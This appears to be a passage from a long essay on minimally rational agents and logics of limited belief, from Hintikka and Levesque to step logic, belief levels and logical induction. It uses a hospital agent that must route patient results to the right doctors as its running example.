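- (A) If two things are both equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to a third line.

The tortoise will not accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal. Achilles asks him to grant a further premise (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C and has Achilles write it down, but still declines to accept Z. He first wants another premise (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing, with a thousand and one steps recorded and several million more that the tortoise expects.

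Carroll drew no moral, but the usual one is that a reasoner must apply a rule of inference, and that no number of extra premises can replace it. Suppose the hospital agent holds the duty and the fact about Dr Adams but does nothing. Engineers might add the sentence "if doctors must get their patients' results and Dr Adams treats Ms Berg, then Dr Adams must get her result". The agent would still do nothing, because the fault is in the code that should draw conclusions from the sentences. An inspector therefore can't establish that an agent has the minimum logic by reading its database.

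The code need not contain a rule called modus ponens. A program that checks truth tables would reach the same conclusion by another route.

### Whether any single inference is indispensable

In 1981 Cherniak left open whether every creature with beliefs must be able to make certain inferences, such as modus ponens. In his 1986 book, *Minimal Rationality*, he held that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular one. Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, pointed out that this view allows for a creature that can do advanced logic but cannot infer A from "A and B".

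Simon Evnine argued that certain logical abilities are necessary for rationality. He did not try to define rationality. Instead he took several conditions that a rational creature plausibly has to meet and tried to show that each brings a logical ability with it:

- A creature that can grasp a theory has to hold several claims together as one view. It must be able to get from the whole to each claim and from the claims to the whole, which is how "and" works.
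- A creature that makes and understands inferences has to see a conclusion as conditional on its premises. So it has some concept of "if" that obeys modus ponens.
- A creature that deliberates has to treat its options as excluding each other, which gives it an "or" that means one and not both.
- If it can also deliberate about whether or not to do something, it has a concept of negation.

Evnine claimed only that if these conditions are necessary for rationality, then so are the abilities.

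The argument about "and" looks weak when applied to a program, which can store a thousand claims separately and use any of them as premises without ever joining them into one. Evnine could reply that such a program doesn't grasp them as a theory, but it is hard to see what the program would be unable to do as a result. The argument about "if" is better, but it depends on his view that making an inference requires some reflective understanding, and explicitly more than a calculating machine has. The argument therefore doesn't cover a hospital agent that reliably sends results to the right doctors without understanding why.

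Cherniak's position is no stronger than the opposing one. He held that two creatures could share the concept "and" even if they used it to make none of the same inferences. Evnine objected that Cherniak supported this only by denying that any particular inference is indispensable, which is the point in dispute.

The inferences an agent must be able to make depend on its duties and how it stores them, so a hospital can list them without first settling which inferences rational creatures in general must make. If the agent stores its duty as the rule "if x treats y, x must get y's result", it needs modus ponens or something equivalent. If it stores a table of patients and permitted recipients, it only needs to look up a row.

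Evnine left out one textbook inference, from A to "A or B", because experiments had found that many people reject it even after coaching. Even people who accept it have little reason to use it.

### What follows and what to infer

"Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" entails "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg or the lift is broken", but no agent should bother to infer the second from the first. The philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) distinguished principles of logic, which concern what follows from what, from principles of inference, which concern how to revise one's beliefs. Modus ponens has no exceptions as a principle of logic, but the corresponding rule of inference does, because it is sometimes better to give up a premise than to accept the conclusion.

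For example, the hospital agent may believe that everyone who treats patients is on the staff list, and that Dr Adams treats Ms Berg. It follows that Dr Adams is on the list. But the personnel office updated the list this morning, and his name is no longer on it. The agent should now doubt that he still treats her. If it always had to accept what follows from its beliefs, it would put him back on the list.

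Harman's other worry was clutter. Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota (2022), in *In Defense of Clutter*, quote the principle from his later work that "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities", and explain that he held it because cognitive resources are limited. Computers have plenty of storage, but the number of trivial consequences grows very fast. Twenty facts yield more than a million different conjunctions, and each one the agent stores is another sentence to search through when it next needs a premise.

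Harman applied this only to explicit beliefs, which an agent stores. Implicit beliefs, which it could derive but hasn't, take up no room. So it makes more sense to specify what the agent must infer when a result arrives than what it must already have inferred.

Harman says that even the rule "avoid inconsistency" has exceptions. The preface paradox, which Cherniak discusses, shows how that could be. An agent may believe each of its 4,000 patient records but also believe that at least one is wrong, since past audits have always found mistakes. These beliefs cannot all be true, but the belief about mistakes is probably correct, and the agent would be worse informed without it.

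### Whether "some" is too vague

In 1971, the philosopher Daniel Dennett had asked what could guide the choice of a standard below perfection. Cherniak replied that the choice depends on the particular agent's psychology, through its memory and the inferences it finds feasible. He also argued that a vague standard can be useful, just as a warning that an antique chair is fragile can stop someone from sitting on it even though nobody has measured how much weight it can hold.

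This is a good defence of a concept used to predict people, but "some" is still too vague to use in a contract, because a supplier whose agent made one useful inference in ten could say it had met the requirement.

In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Daniel Hoek makes a similar complaint about theories that rank inferences by the form of sentences, and offers a sharper boundary for what an agent must infer. He treats a belief as an answer to a question. An agent with a view on a question must have matching views on all its parts, so anyone who believes that today is 13 March must also believe that the month is March. Someone who has never considered two questions together need not have combined the answers.

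On this account, the hospital agent must follow modus ponens in a single case. Suppose it has a view on the joint question of whether Dr Adams treats Ms Berg and whether he must get her result. Its view is that if he treats her, he must get her result. It also believes that he treats her. Because this belief answers part of the joint question, the agent's view on the joint question must include it. That view then entails that he must get the result.

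The boundary is sharp, but it requires more of an agent as the question gets bigger. Which of twenty patients has which of nineteen beds is a single question, yet a modern solver can fail to find a contradiction in the answers. Hoek allows that limited agents cannot take on questions that are too big, but somebody still has to decide how big a question the agent must be able to handle.

Clifford Hooker's *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality* (1994) gives a reason why we could not set the least logic an agent must have by describing an ideal reasoner and then allowing a margin of error. Hooker distinguishes idealisations that only simplify quantities, which a theorist can reverse, from those that remove essential structure. On Hooker's reading, Cherniak puts the traditional theories of rationality in the second group. Hooker uses the distinction to defend Cherniak against common criticisms,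 but also thinks it leads to a more radical break with formal theories of rationality than Cherniak contemplated.

A theory of an agent with unlimited time and memory cannot be corrected to fit a real agent in the way that an engineer can add air resistance to a calculation that ignored it. The unlimited agent never has to choose what to infer, which records to fetch or when to stop, so the theory has no account of these choices to correct. "Complete to within five per cent" also means little when the number of consequences is infinite.

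Sonja Smets and Solaki, in *The effort of reasoning*, build the agent's limits into the logic itself. Each inference rule uses a set amount of resources such as time and memory, and the agent has a limited capacity of each. The agent can apply a rule only if the rule is available to it and it has enough capacity left. Applying the rule then reduces that capacity by the amount used.

Their example is a puzzle about two muddy children. Each can see the other's forehead but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either knows if she is. Child b says no. Child a could now reason that if she were clean, b would have seen no mud and would have answered yes, so she must be muddy herself. This takes two steps:

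1. From "if I am not muddy, b does not answer no", she derives "if b answers no, I am muddy". This costs 5 units of time and 2 of memory.
2. From that and "b answered no", she derives "I am muddy" by modus ponens. This costs 2 units of each.

She starts with 5 units of time and 7 of memory. After the first step she has no time and 5 units of memory left, so she cannot take the second step, even though it is easy. If she had started with 7 units of time, she would have finished.

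The numbers are invented. Smets and Solaki say that the experimental evidence supports an ordering of rules by difficulty, but that assigning exact values needs more data. This is less of a problem for software, because engineers can measure how long each kind of inference takes on the machine that will run it. Smets and Solaki also give a sound and complete set of axioms for their system, but this is an external logic, and the child it describes has an incomplete one by design. The system does not specify which inferences an agent should make among those its resources allow. A designer has to decide that based on the agent's purpose.

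### A test for the hospital agent

Cherniak separated what an agent must infer to have beliefs at all from what it ought to infer. It ought to make every sound inference that is feasible and apparently useful. People often fall short of this through forgetfulness and still have beliefs. The hospital should hold its agent to the higher standard for the few inferences on which its duties depend. A single failure on one of these would be enough to keep the agent out of service, though it wouldn't prove that the agent has no beliefs.

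| What the agent holds | What it must always infer | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor must get the results of the patients he or she treats; Dr Adams treats Ms Berg | Dr Adams must get this result | The result arrives and nothing goes to Dr Adams |
| Ms Berg is on Ward 4 and Dr Adams treats her | Dr Adams treats her | The agent sends the result when the two facts have separate entries, but not when they share one |
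| Ms Berg's doctor is staff member 117; staff member 117 is Dr Adams | Ms Berg's doctor is Dr Adams | The agent reports that it cannot find her doctor |
| No insurer may get a result; the person asking works for Ms Berg's insurer and is asking on its behalf | This person may not get the result | The agent releases the result |
| One record names Dr Adams as her only doctor; another names only Dr Chen | The records conflict | The agent picks one and reports no conflict |

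The agent may miss anything that doesn't affect who gets a result. This includes trivial consequences, such as the one about the lift, and contradictions in records it has no reason to consult. It may also miss consequences that require a long search through combinations, such as the fact that twenty patients can't fit into nineteen beds. If a duty came to depend on such an inference, the hospital would have to rewrite the duty or give the task to another program.

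Testers should judge the agent by what it sends. An agent that can state that Dr Adams must get the result but doesn't send it has passed only the assent theory's test. Testers should also replace Dr Adams with Dr Chen in the records and check that the next result goes to Dr Chen and not to Dr Adams. This catches an agent that sends everything to Dr Adams regardless of the records, as well as one that sends everything to everybody.

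When the agent fails, the testers can put both premises into a single query. If it now draws the conclusion, the rule works and the fault lies in how the agent finds its records, as with Smith and the match. If it still draws no conclusion, then like the tortoise it is not applying the rule, and adding more sentences to the database will not help.

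## Choosing a sound logic that is deliberately incomplete

The hospital's test lists five inferences that its agent must always make. The designers now need a logic that allows all five, never derives a falsehood from true premises, and has limits they can describe in advance. Logicians have proposed several such logics since the early 1980s, mostly to repair the standard logic of belief, in which an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

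### How the standard logic produces omniscience

The standard account comes from Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An agent that lacks information can't tell which of several possible worlds it is in. When the telephone rings on Ms Berg's ward, the caller is Dr Adams in some of the worlds the agent considers possible and an insurer in others. The agent believes whatever is true in all of them. With R for the set of worlds it considers possible and Bφ for "the agent believes φ", the definition is:

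Bφ holds if and only if φ is true in every world in R.

Logical omniscience follows in three steps:

1. Suppose the agent believes every sentence in Γ. By the definition, all of those sentences are true in every world in R.
2. Suppose φ follows from Γ. Then φ is true in every world where all of Γ is true, and so in every world in R.
3. By the definition again, the agent believes φ.

This holds however long the proof of φ is. If Γ is empty, the agent believes every logical truth, by the same argument. If the agent's records contradict each other, no world fits them, so R is empty and the agent trivially believes every sentence.

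Kurt Konolige, then at the research institute SRI International, showed how odd this is at the start of *Belief and Incompleteness*. Two AI programs are about to play chess. The first asks whether the second knows the rules, and it does. The first points out that the second must then also know whether White has a forced win. The second agrees on reflection, and they decide there is no reason to play.

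Under the standard definition, the programs reason correctly. Chess is a finite game, so either White can force a win or Black can prevent one, and the rules determine which. The right answer is therefore true in every world where the rules hold, so anyone who believes the rules also believes the answer. But Konolige noted that not even the fastest foreseeable computer could search the whole game tree to find it.

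The definition is acceptable as an account of what an agent's information implies. A designer can use it as an external logic, for example to check whether anything in the hospital's database would permit a disclosure to an insurer. But the designer can't use it to predict what the agent will do when a call comes in.

### Explicit and implicit belief

Levesque's *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984) keeps the standard possible-worlds definition for implicit belief, so an agent implicitly believes every consequence of what it holds. For explicit belief, it replaces worlds with situations, in which a statement may be true, false, both or neither. The agent explicitly believes what is true in every situation it considers possible.

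This is very simple if the designers write the agent's beliefs as clauses. A clause is a list of simple statements or their negations joined by "or", so "if A then B" becomes "not A or B". Setting aside the belief levels described below, an agent of Levesque's kind believes a clause exactly when that clause contains a clause the agent has stored. If it has stored "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg", it also believes "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg or the lift is broken". A program can check this by comparing each stored clause with each clause in the question, which is fast even for a large database.

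An agent that uses this logic loses modus ponens. Suppose it has stored "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" and "Dr Adams does not treat Ms Berg, or he must get her result". In a situation where the first sentence is both true and false, both sentences are true whether or not he must get the result. So the agent need not believe that he must get it, and it fails the first item in the hospital's test. It can still infer "A or B" from A, but that inference is nearly useless.

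Levesque's logic handles contradictions well. If two records name different people as Ms Berg's only doctor, the agent believes both records but does not use the contradiction to infer anything about unrelated subjects such as insurers.

### Awareness

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern gave each agent a list of the sentences it is aware of. The agent explicitly believes a sentence if it implicitly believes it and the sentence is on the list. If the list contains every sentence, the agent is omniscient again. If it contains "A" and "if A then B" but leaves out "B", the agent can explicitly believe the first two but not the third.

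This is flexible, but it doesn't explain why a sentence would be missing from the list, as Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) complained in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*. The chess program has just heard the question about White's forced win, so it is aware of the question in any ordinary sense. Fagin and Halpern could say that the program becomes aware of the answer only after working it out, but then the list just records the results of a computation that the logic doesn't describe.

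Another idea in the same paper is to treat an agent as a "society of minds", each with its own group of beliefs. The groups may contradict each other, and the agent need not combine them. This idea is close to Cherniak's divided memory, and it describes a hospital agent whose staff rota and laboratory results are in separate systems.

Philosophers have since developed the idea of awareness into theories of what a sentence is about. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could know whether England could avoid a war with France, but he had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p is logically equivalent to "p, and either q or not q", so in the standard logic he knows whether one is true exactly if he knows whether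 the other is. Kubyshkina and Petrolo let him be ignorant of the second alone. In their semantics, an agent is ignorant whether φ is true if either of two conditions holds:

- φ involves a topic that the agent does not grasp.
- φ is true in some of the worlds the agent considers possible and false in others.

They give sound and complete systems for this and for two other kinds of ignorance. But once the agent grasps the topic, only the second condition remains, which is the standard account. The chess program understands every concept in the rules of chess, so according to the theory it would still know whether White can force a win. The theory is useful for an agent that lacks a concept, such as a hospital agent that can't represent a power of attorney, but not for one that lacks the time to work out the answer.

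### An incomplete set of rules

Konolige's own remedy was to define belief by how an agent derives it rather than by possible worlds. He published the approach in *A Deductive Model of Belief* (1983) and developed it in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics* (1984). In his model, an agent has a base set of sentences and a set of inference rules, and it believes whatever the rules derive from the base set. The rules may be incomplete, but if each rule is sound, so is the agent's logic.

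The hospital could give its agent modus ponens and the rules for splitting and joining "and" statements. The agent would then infer that Dr Adams must get Ms Berg's result, but it would miss the earlier inference from Ms Berg's closed file to her absence from the ward. The designers can find such gaps before the agent goes into service by working out which valid conclusions the rules can't derive.

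But Konolige's model puts no limit on the number of inference steps. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis objected that its agents believe everything their rules can reach, however much effort that takes. Suppose a chess program has rules for listing the legal moves and for judging a position from the positions that can follow it. Applied often enough, those rules determine whether White has a forced win, so under the model the program already believes the answer. Removing one of the rules would prevent this, but then the program could not look even two moves ahead. The designers would have to write a depth limit into the rules themselves.

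### One tick of time for each inference

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis dated every belief. In their step logic, which later work calls active logic, the agent applies its rules at each step to what it believed at the step before. The hospital agent might reason like this:

| Step | New beliefs |
|---|---|
| 1 | Dr Adams treats Ms Berg. If he treats her, he must get her result. If he must get her result, the agent must message him. |
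| 2 | Dr Adams must get her result. |
| 3 | The agent must message him. |

At step 2 the agent does not yet believe that it must message him, although this follows from what it believed at step 1. *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests thinking of a step as perhaps a tenth of a second.

The agent also keeps track of the time. At step 2 it believes "Now(2)", and at step 3 it has to drop that belief because it has become false. This lets the agent reason about a deadline as it approaches. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis designed the logic with a particular problem in mind, in which Dudley must save Nell from an oncoming train and every second he spends planning leaves him less time to act. They did not yet have a solution to it.

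The passage of time also affects what the agent can know about itself. If the agent tried to record at step 5 everything it doesn't believe at step 5, the list would be infinite, and each entry would change the set of beliefs it described. So when the agent checks what it doesn't believe, Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis let it look only at the previous step. *Step-Logic and the Three-Wise-Men Problem* applies the method to a relative of the muddy-children puzzle, in which each wise man, unlike an omniscient reasoner, learns something from how long the others stay silent.

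The simplest version of step logic eventually proves every truth of propositional logic, so it is incomplete only in the sense that some truths remain unproved at any given moment. In *Thinking takes time*, Nirkhe, Kraus and Perlis combined the approach with modal logic and gave a sound and complete characterisation of the result. The external logic describing the agent is complete, but the agent still needs time to reach each conclusion.

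An agent of this kind never has a final set of beliefs, so any description of what it believes must specify a time. Its steps may also take unequal amounts of time, because at each one the agent draws every conclusion its rules allow from the previous step, and these conclusions can multiply. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted the number to stay small but admitted that their idealisation did not ensure this. If the number grows, a real computer will take far longer over step 40 than over step 2, and a limit of 40 steps will no longer keep the reasoning within four seconds.

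### Limiting the number of cases

Levesque later helped to develop a logic that keeps modus ponens but has a limit that designers can state. The logic sorts an agent's beliefs into levels. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018) analyse how much computation it requires in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*.

Level 0 contains the stored clauses and whatever the agent can derive from them by two rules. The first, as in Levesque's first system, lets the agent derive any longer clause that contains a clause it already has. The second, unit propagation, removes from a clause any part that a known fact contradicts, and modus ponens is a special case of it. For example, from "Dr Adams or Dr Chen treats Ms Berg" and "Dr Chen does not treat Ms Berg", the agent derives "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" by unit propagation.

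Each further level allows one more case split. The agent picks a question whose answer it doesn't know, such as what the caller's job is, and assumes each possible answer in turn. It believes a conclusion at level k + 1 if it can pick a question for which every possible answer leads to that conclusion at level k.

Suppose somebody telephones for Ms Berg's result, and the hospital agent believes:

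1. The caller is the doctor or the ward nurse.
2. The caller is not the doctor, or the caller may be told.
3. The caller is not the ward nurse, or the caller may be told.

Clause 2 is the rule that the doctor may be told, and clause 3 is the same rule for the nurse. Together, the three beliefs imply that the caller may be told, but the agent doesn't believe this at level 0. Unit propagation needs a definite fact to start from, and all three beliefs contain an "or". The agent also hasn't stored any clause that is contained in "the caller may be told".

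At level 1 the agent can split on the caller's job:

- If the caller is the doctor, clause 2 gives "the caller may be told".
- If the caller is the ward nurse, clause 3 gives "the caller may be told".
- If the caller is anyone else, clause 1 is false, so this case can't arise.

The agent reaches the conclusion in every case that can arise, so it believes at level 1 that the caller may be told, even though it still doesn't know who is calling.

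Many provers can make this inference without a case split. They begin by adding the denial of the conclusion, here "the caller may not be told". Unit propagation then gives "the caller is not the doctor" from clause 2 and "the caller is not the ward nurse" from clause 3, which together contradict clause 1. The definition of level 0 excludes adding the denial, so level 0 does not measure how hard the inference is for every kind of prover. A designer could allow this step without making the agent unsound.

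The limit can also let an agent believe two facts without believing a conclusion that follows from them together. Suppose the agent needs one split to establish that the caller may be told, and another to establish that the result is ready, because it doesn't know which of two laboratories did the test. It believes each fact at level 1, but it may not believe at level 1 that it should read out the result, because that requires both splits. If it has already stored "the caller may be told" as a fact, one split is enough. What it can infer then depends on which questions it has answered before, and testers have to take this into account.

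The logic is sound at every level because the agent considers every possible answer before it draws a conclusion. It is also eventually complete, because the agent can derive everything that follows from its beliefs once the number of permitted splits equals the number of unknown terms in those beliefs and the question.

What Chen and colleagues found about the cost depends on whether the designers fix the level beforehand:

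- For a fixed level k, a program can answer in time polynomial in n, the combined size of the beliefs and the question. The known procedure has a worst-case bound proportional to 2ᵏnᵏ⁺³. Each extra level multiplies the bound by 2n, or by 2,000 if n is 1,000.
- If the level is part of the question, so that it can be as high as anyone likes, the problem is PSPACE-complete. It stays so even for purely propositional beliefs.
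- If the number of unknown terms is fixed, the problem is polynomial again, since extra splits eventually have nothing left to split.

The second result is surprising because unrestricted propositional reasoning is only coNP-complete, and so probably easier. A prover with no limit can split on everything in any order, but one with a limited number of splits has to choose them well. The best second split may depend on the result of the first, so finding the best plan can be harder than solving the original problem.

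Chen and colleagues also asked whether a better algorithm could stop the exponent from growing with the level. For an arbitrary number of terms and possible values, they proved that the problem is complete for a complexity class called AW[P], which makes such an algorithm very unlikely. Such algorithms exist when both the number of terms and the number of possible values are small. Belief levels are worth using when the level is low, perhaps 0, 1 or 2. If an agent needs level 12, an ordinary complete solver is worth considering. Earlier experiments by Christoph Schwering, one of Chen's co-authors, suggest that low levels are often enough for Sudoku and Minesweeper, though both games are more orderly than a hospital.

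Belief levels address Levesque and Brachman's worry that nobody could specify what a time-limited prover would answer. A level such as "everything that needs at most one case split" includes the same conclusions on a slow computer as on a fast one.

A designer can limit the nesting of beliefs about beliefs in a similar way. In *Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (2023), Arthaud and Rinard give each agent a depth, and an agent can know a statement only if the agent's depth is at least the number of nested layers of "knows that" in the statement. They prove that in a muddy-children puzzle with k muddy children, a child can find the solution only if she has a depth of at least k − 1 and knows that she does. Reasoning about two or more such agents is still PSPACE-complete. The limit also doesn't restrict reasoning about ordinary facts, which have no layers. An agent with depth 0 knows every propositional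 consequence of the facts it knows, including that twenty patients can't fit into nineteen beds.

### Easy steps add up to hard ones

Making an agent competent but not omniscient is difficult because, as Artemov and Kuznets (2014) observe in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, almost any hard inference consists of easy steps. Suppose an agent knows the axioms of propositional logic and makes every inference that modus ponens allows. It knows the first line of any proof from those axioms, because that line is an axiom. If it knows every line up to some point, it also knows the next one, which is either another axiom or follows from two earlier lines by modus ponens. The agent therefore knows the last line of every such proof, however long, so it knows everything that can be proved from the axioms.

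The argument requires a set of easy steps that is complete when the agent repeats them without limit. Levesque's first system avoids the argument by giving up modus ponens, and Konolige's does so by leaving out some other rule. An awareness list can block any single step, but Artemov and Kuznets think that such filters generally make the agent irrational. They also argue that a filter can't explain why a program can solve noughts and crosses but not chess. Both are finite games whose rules settle whether the first player can force a win, and the program may be aware of everything relevant in both. Chess is harder only because it takes vastly more work.

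Their answer is to measure the work. They propose two tests for a logic of knowledge:

- The weak test requires that whenever the logic proves "the agent knows F", there is a proof of F whose size is at most polynomial in the length of that statement.
- The strong test requires a polynomial-time algorithm that constructs a proof of F from the statement.

The standard logic fails both the weak and the strong test unless some widely believed conjectures are false. In its notation, "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. If the logic passed the weak test, every propositional truth would therefore have a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of that truth, and NP would equal coNP. If it passed the strong test, P would equal NP.

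Artemov and Kuznets then include the number of proof steps in the statement. Instead of "the agent knows F", their logic has "the agent can know F in n steps", and the number n adds n to the statement's length. An axiom takes one step. If "if A then B" takes m steps and A takes n, then B takes m + n + 1. A claim to know something difficult is therefore long, and the logic passes the weak test if one measures a proof by its number of lines. If the statement also shows how the steps fit together, the logic passes when one counts every symbol. If it names the axioms as well, the result is a form of justification logic, in which every claim to knowledge includes instructions for rebuilding the proof, and this logic passes the strong test.

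None of this makes an agent faster. Their logic allows the statement "The agent can know this in a billion steps", and a hospital would want to know how long a billion steps take. But it would be reasonable to require a supplier to state the number of steps. A more serious limitation is that their analysis covers only what an agent can prove without assumptions. They leave conclusions from assumptions to future work, and the hospital agent draws nearly all its conclusions from its records, which are assumptions.

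### Degrees of belief

An agent could also assign a probability to a conclusion that it has not yet proved or refuted. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so every provable statement must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly say 10 per cent, but a perfect probabilistic reasoner has to say 0 or 100 per cent.

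Their theory, which first appeared in a longer paper in 2016, treats the agent's probability for a sentence as the price at which it will buy or sell a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually settles sentences. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader using a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover.

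This condition makes each probability eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could go on buying low and selling high forever. It also makes the final probabilities obey the laws of probability, so the price of any provable sentence approaches one dollar. A sentence that the theory can neither prove nor refute ends up strictly between 0 and 1. The condition also leads the agent to learn patterns it cannot prove, for example that about a tenth of the digits of π are sevens.

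These guarantees hold only in the limit, and the theory sets no date by which a particular probability must be close to its final value. The 2016 paper proves that changing an agent's probabilities on any finite number of days does not stop it from being a logical inductor. Suppose the hospital's rules forbid disclosure to insurers, and someone sets the probability of "an insurer may have the result" to 99 per cent for the first 10,000 days. The agent would still be a logical inductor, but the hospital would have to wait more than 27 years before the guarantees could help. Logical induction shows that a reasoner with limited resources can be coherent in the long run, which is a substantial theoretical result, but it does not guarantee a correct answer about a call the hospital has just received.

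### A choice for the hospital agent

Belief levels suit the hospital agent best. Because its database lists every patient and staff member, the designers can turn each general rule into ordinary clauses. If they also write clauses that match staff numbers to names, all five inferences in the hospital's test need only level 0. At level 1, the agent can also deal with an unidentified caller who must be one of two permitted people.

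If two records conflict about who Ms Berg's only doctor is, unit propagation removes every literal from a clause, leaving it empty. Every clause contains the empty clause, so the agent would then answer "yes" to any question, including whether the insurer may have the result. The agent must therefore also check for an empty clause before answering, and report a conflict if it finds one. Step logic handles conflicts better, because an agent using it can notice that it believes both a statement and its negation, and repair the error as part of its ordinary reasoning.

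| System | What the agent believes | Main cost | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds | Everything that follows | No real agent can keep up | Designers want to check what a database implies |
| Levesque's explicit belief | Any clause that contains a stored one | No modus ponens | The agent only looks things up, in records that may conflict |
| Awareness or topics | Whatever follows, if it is on a list or within a topic | Ignores computing time | The agent lacks some concepts |
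| Deduction model | Whatever its rules can reach | Ignores the number of steps | The rules are few and the proofs always short |
| Step or active logic | Whatever it has reached so far | No final set of beliefs, and steps may slow down | Facts and deadlines change while the agent reasons |
| Belief levels | Whatever it can reach with k case splits | The cost rises steeply with k | The records leave a few either-or gaps |
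| Depth-bounded logic | Everything up to a set depth of nesting | Still omniscient about plain facts | The agent reasons about what others know |
| Step-counted knowledge | What it can prove, with the cost stated | Does not yet cover conclusions from records | A supplier must say how much work a claim takes |
| Logical induction | Probabilities that become coherent in the limit | No guarantee on any given day | Theorists study long-run reasoning under uncertainty |

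## Deciding how much unsound inference to allow

Belief levels keep the hospital agent sound, meaning that its conclusions are true if its records are. But the records do not settle everything it has to act on. They may name the doctor who treated Ms Berg last week and have no entry for today, or the only clue may be a nurse's handover note in ordinary English. No sound rule can derive the name of today's doctor from either. Unless the agent passes every such case to a clerk, its designers have to let it make some inferences that could be wrong.

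### Missed conclusions and false ones

Acting on conclusions that don't follow (unsoundness) is usually worse than missing some that do (incompleteness). When the hospital agent can't work out who Ms Berg's doctor is, it can report this, and a clerk can look up the name. If it wrongly infers that a caller is her doctor, it can't tell that conclusion from a true one, so it reads her result to the caller. It also uses the false conclusion as a premise, and may infer that the caller's clinic is treating her and copy her later results to the clinic too.

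There are exceptions. If the agent misses a dangerous potassium level in a blood test and tells nobody, the patient could die. Incompleteness also leads to unsoundness when an agent treats whatever it can't prove as false, as Prolog programs do. Suppose the hospital's rule is "release the result unless the caller works for an insurer". If such an agent fails to connect the caller's company with the insurer that owns it, it will release the result. Under the rule "release the result only to someone who treats the patient", an agent with the same gap would refuse. So designers who accept an incomplete logic should recheck every rule that contains "unless" or "not".

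### How one contradiction proves everything

Suppose two clerks have updated Ms Berg's file, and the agent now holds both "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" and "Dr Adams does not treat Ms Berg". Classical logic lets it continue as follows:

1. Dr Adams treats Ms Berg, or her insurer may have the result. (This follows from the first record, because "A" entails "A or B".)
2. Dr Adams does not treat Ms Berg. (This is the second record.)
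3. Her insurer may have the result. (Line 2 rules out the first half of line 1.)

The same steps could prove any sentence, not just the one about the insurer. Logicians call this explosion. Every step is sound, since no possible situation makes both records true and the conclusion false, so soundness gives little protection once the records conflict.

Paraconsistent logics block the third line. Finger and Wassermann, in *Approximate and Limited Reasoning*, trace them to Newton da Costa's work at the end of the 1950s and give the example of a shop database with contradictory entries about one product. It would be unreasonable for that mistake to spoil the information about every other product. In the logics they describe, as in Levesque's, a sentence and its negation may both be true, so lines 1 and 2 can be true while line 3 is false. These logics derive some but not all of what classical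 logic derives, and nothing more, so by its standards they are sound but incomplete.

People use the blocked step all the time, for example to get from "Dr Adams or Dr Chen treats her" and "Dr Chen does not" to "Dr Adams does". Da Costa's system therefore lets designers mark some sentences as well behaved, and negation works classically for those. Levesque's logic loses modus ponens, but Finger and Wassermann show that designers can keep it by giving the logic its own "if" instead of writing "if A then B" as a clause.

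Another approach is to reason from the largest consistent subsets of the records. Here there are two, each containing one of the conflicting entries, and a cautious agent accepts only what follows from both. This takes a lot of computation because each further conflict can double the number of subsets. In *Approximate Coherence-Based Reasoning*, Koriche looks for approximations that take less. Since the hospital agent already reports conflicts, it needs one of these methods only if it must keep reasoning from the conflicting records before the conflicts are resolved.

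### Defaults that the agent can withdraw

To fill in the missing entry for today's doctor, the agent needs a default, a rule that it may follow unless it knows a reason not to. In the style of Raymond Reiter's 1980 default logic, the rule might be that if x treated y last week, and nothing the agent believes rules out that x treats y today, then the agent concludes that x treats y today.

At nine o'clock the agent applies this rule, concludes that Dr Adams treats Ms Berg and drafts a message to him. At ten the agent receives the new rota, which lists Dr Chen in his place, so it withdraws its conclusion and addresses the message to Dr Chen instead. Classical logic doesn't allow an agent to withdraw a conclusion this way, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added.

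Withdrawing the conclusion doesn't mean the agent made an error. At nine it applied a reasonable rule correctly to everything it knew, and it should do the same tomorrow. By contrast, an agent that infers "Dr Adams treats Ms Berg" from the fact that he once received her result has reasoned badly even if he does treat her, and this is clear without new evidence. Designers correct this kind of error by changing the rule. They don't need to change a default rule just because the agent withdrew one of its conclusions, although if a third of patients changed doctor every week, the hospital would want a better default.

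The agent also has to record which conclusions depend on a default, so that when it drops its conclusion about Dr Adams, it also discards the draft addressed to him. But it can't withdraw a message it has already sent. If it sends the result at nine and corrects its beliefs at ten, Dr Adams has already read something he may no longer be entitled to see.

Defaults don't always save computing time either, because the agent must check that a conclusion is consistent with everything in its records. A limited search, like that of Minsky's robot at the kerb, is quicker but gives the agent a second way to be wrong, because it may miss a relevant record.

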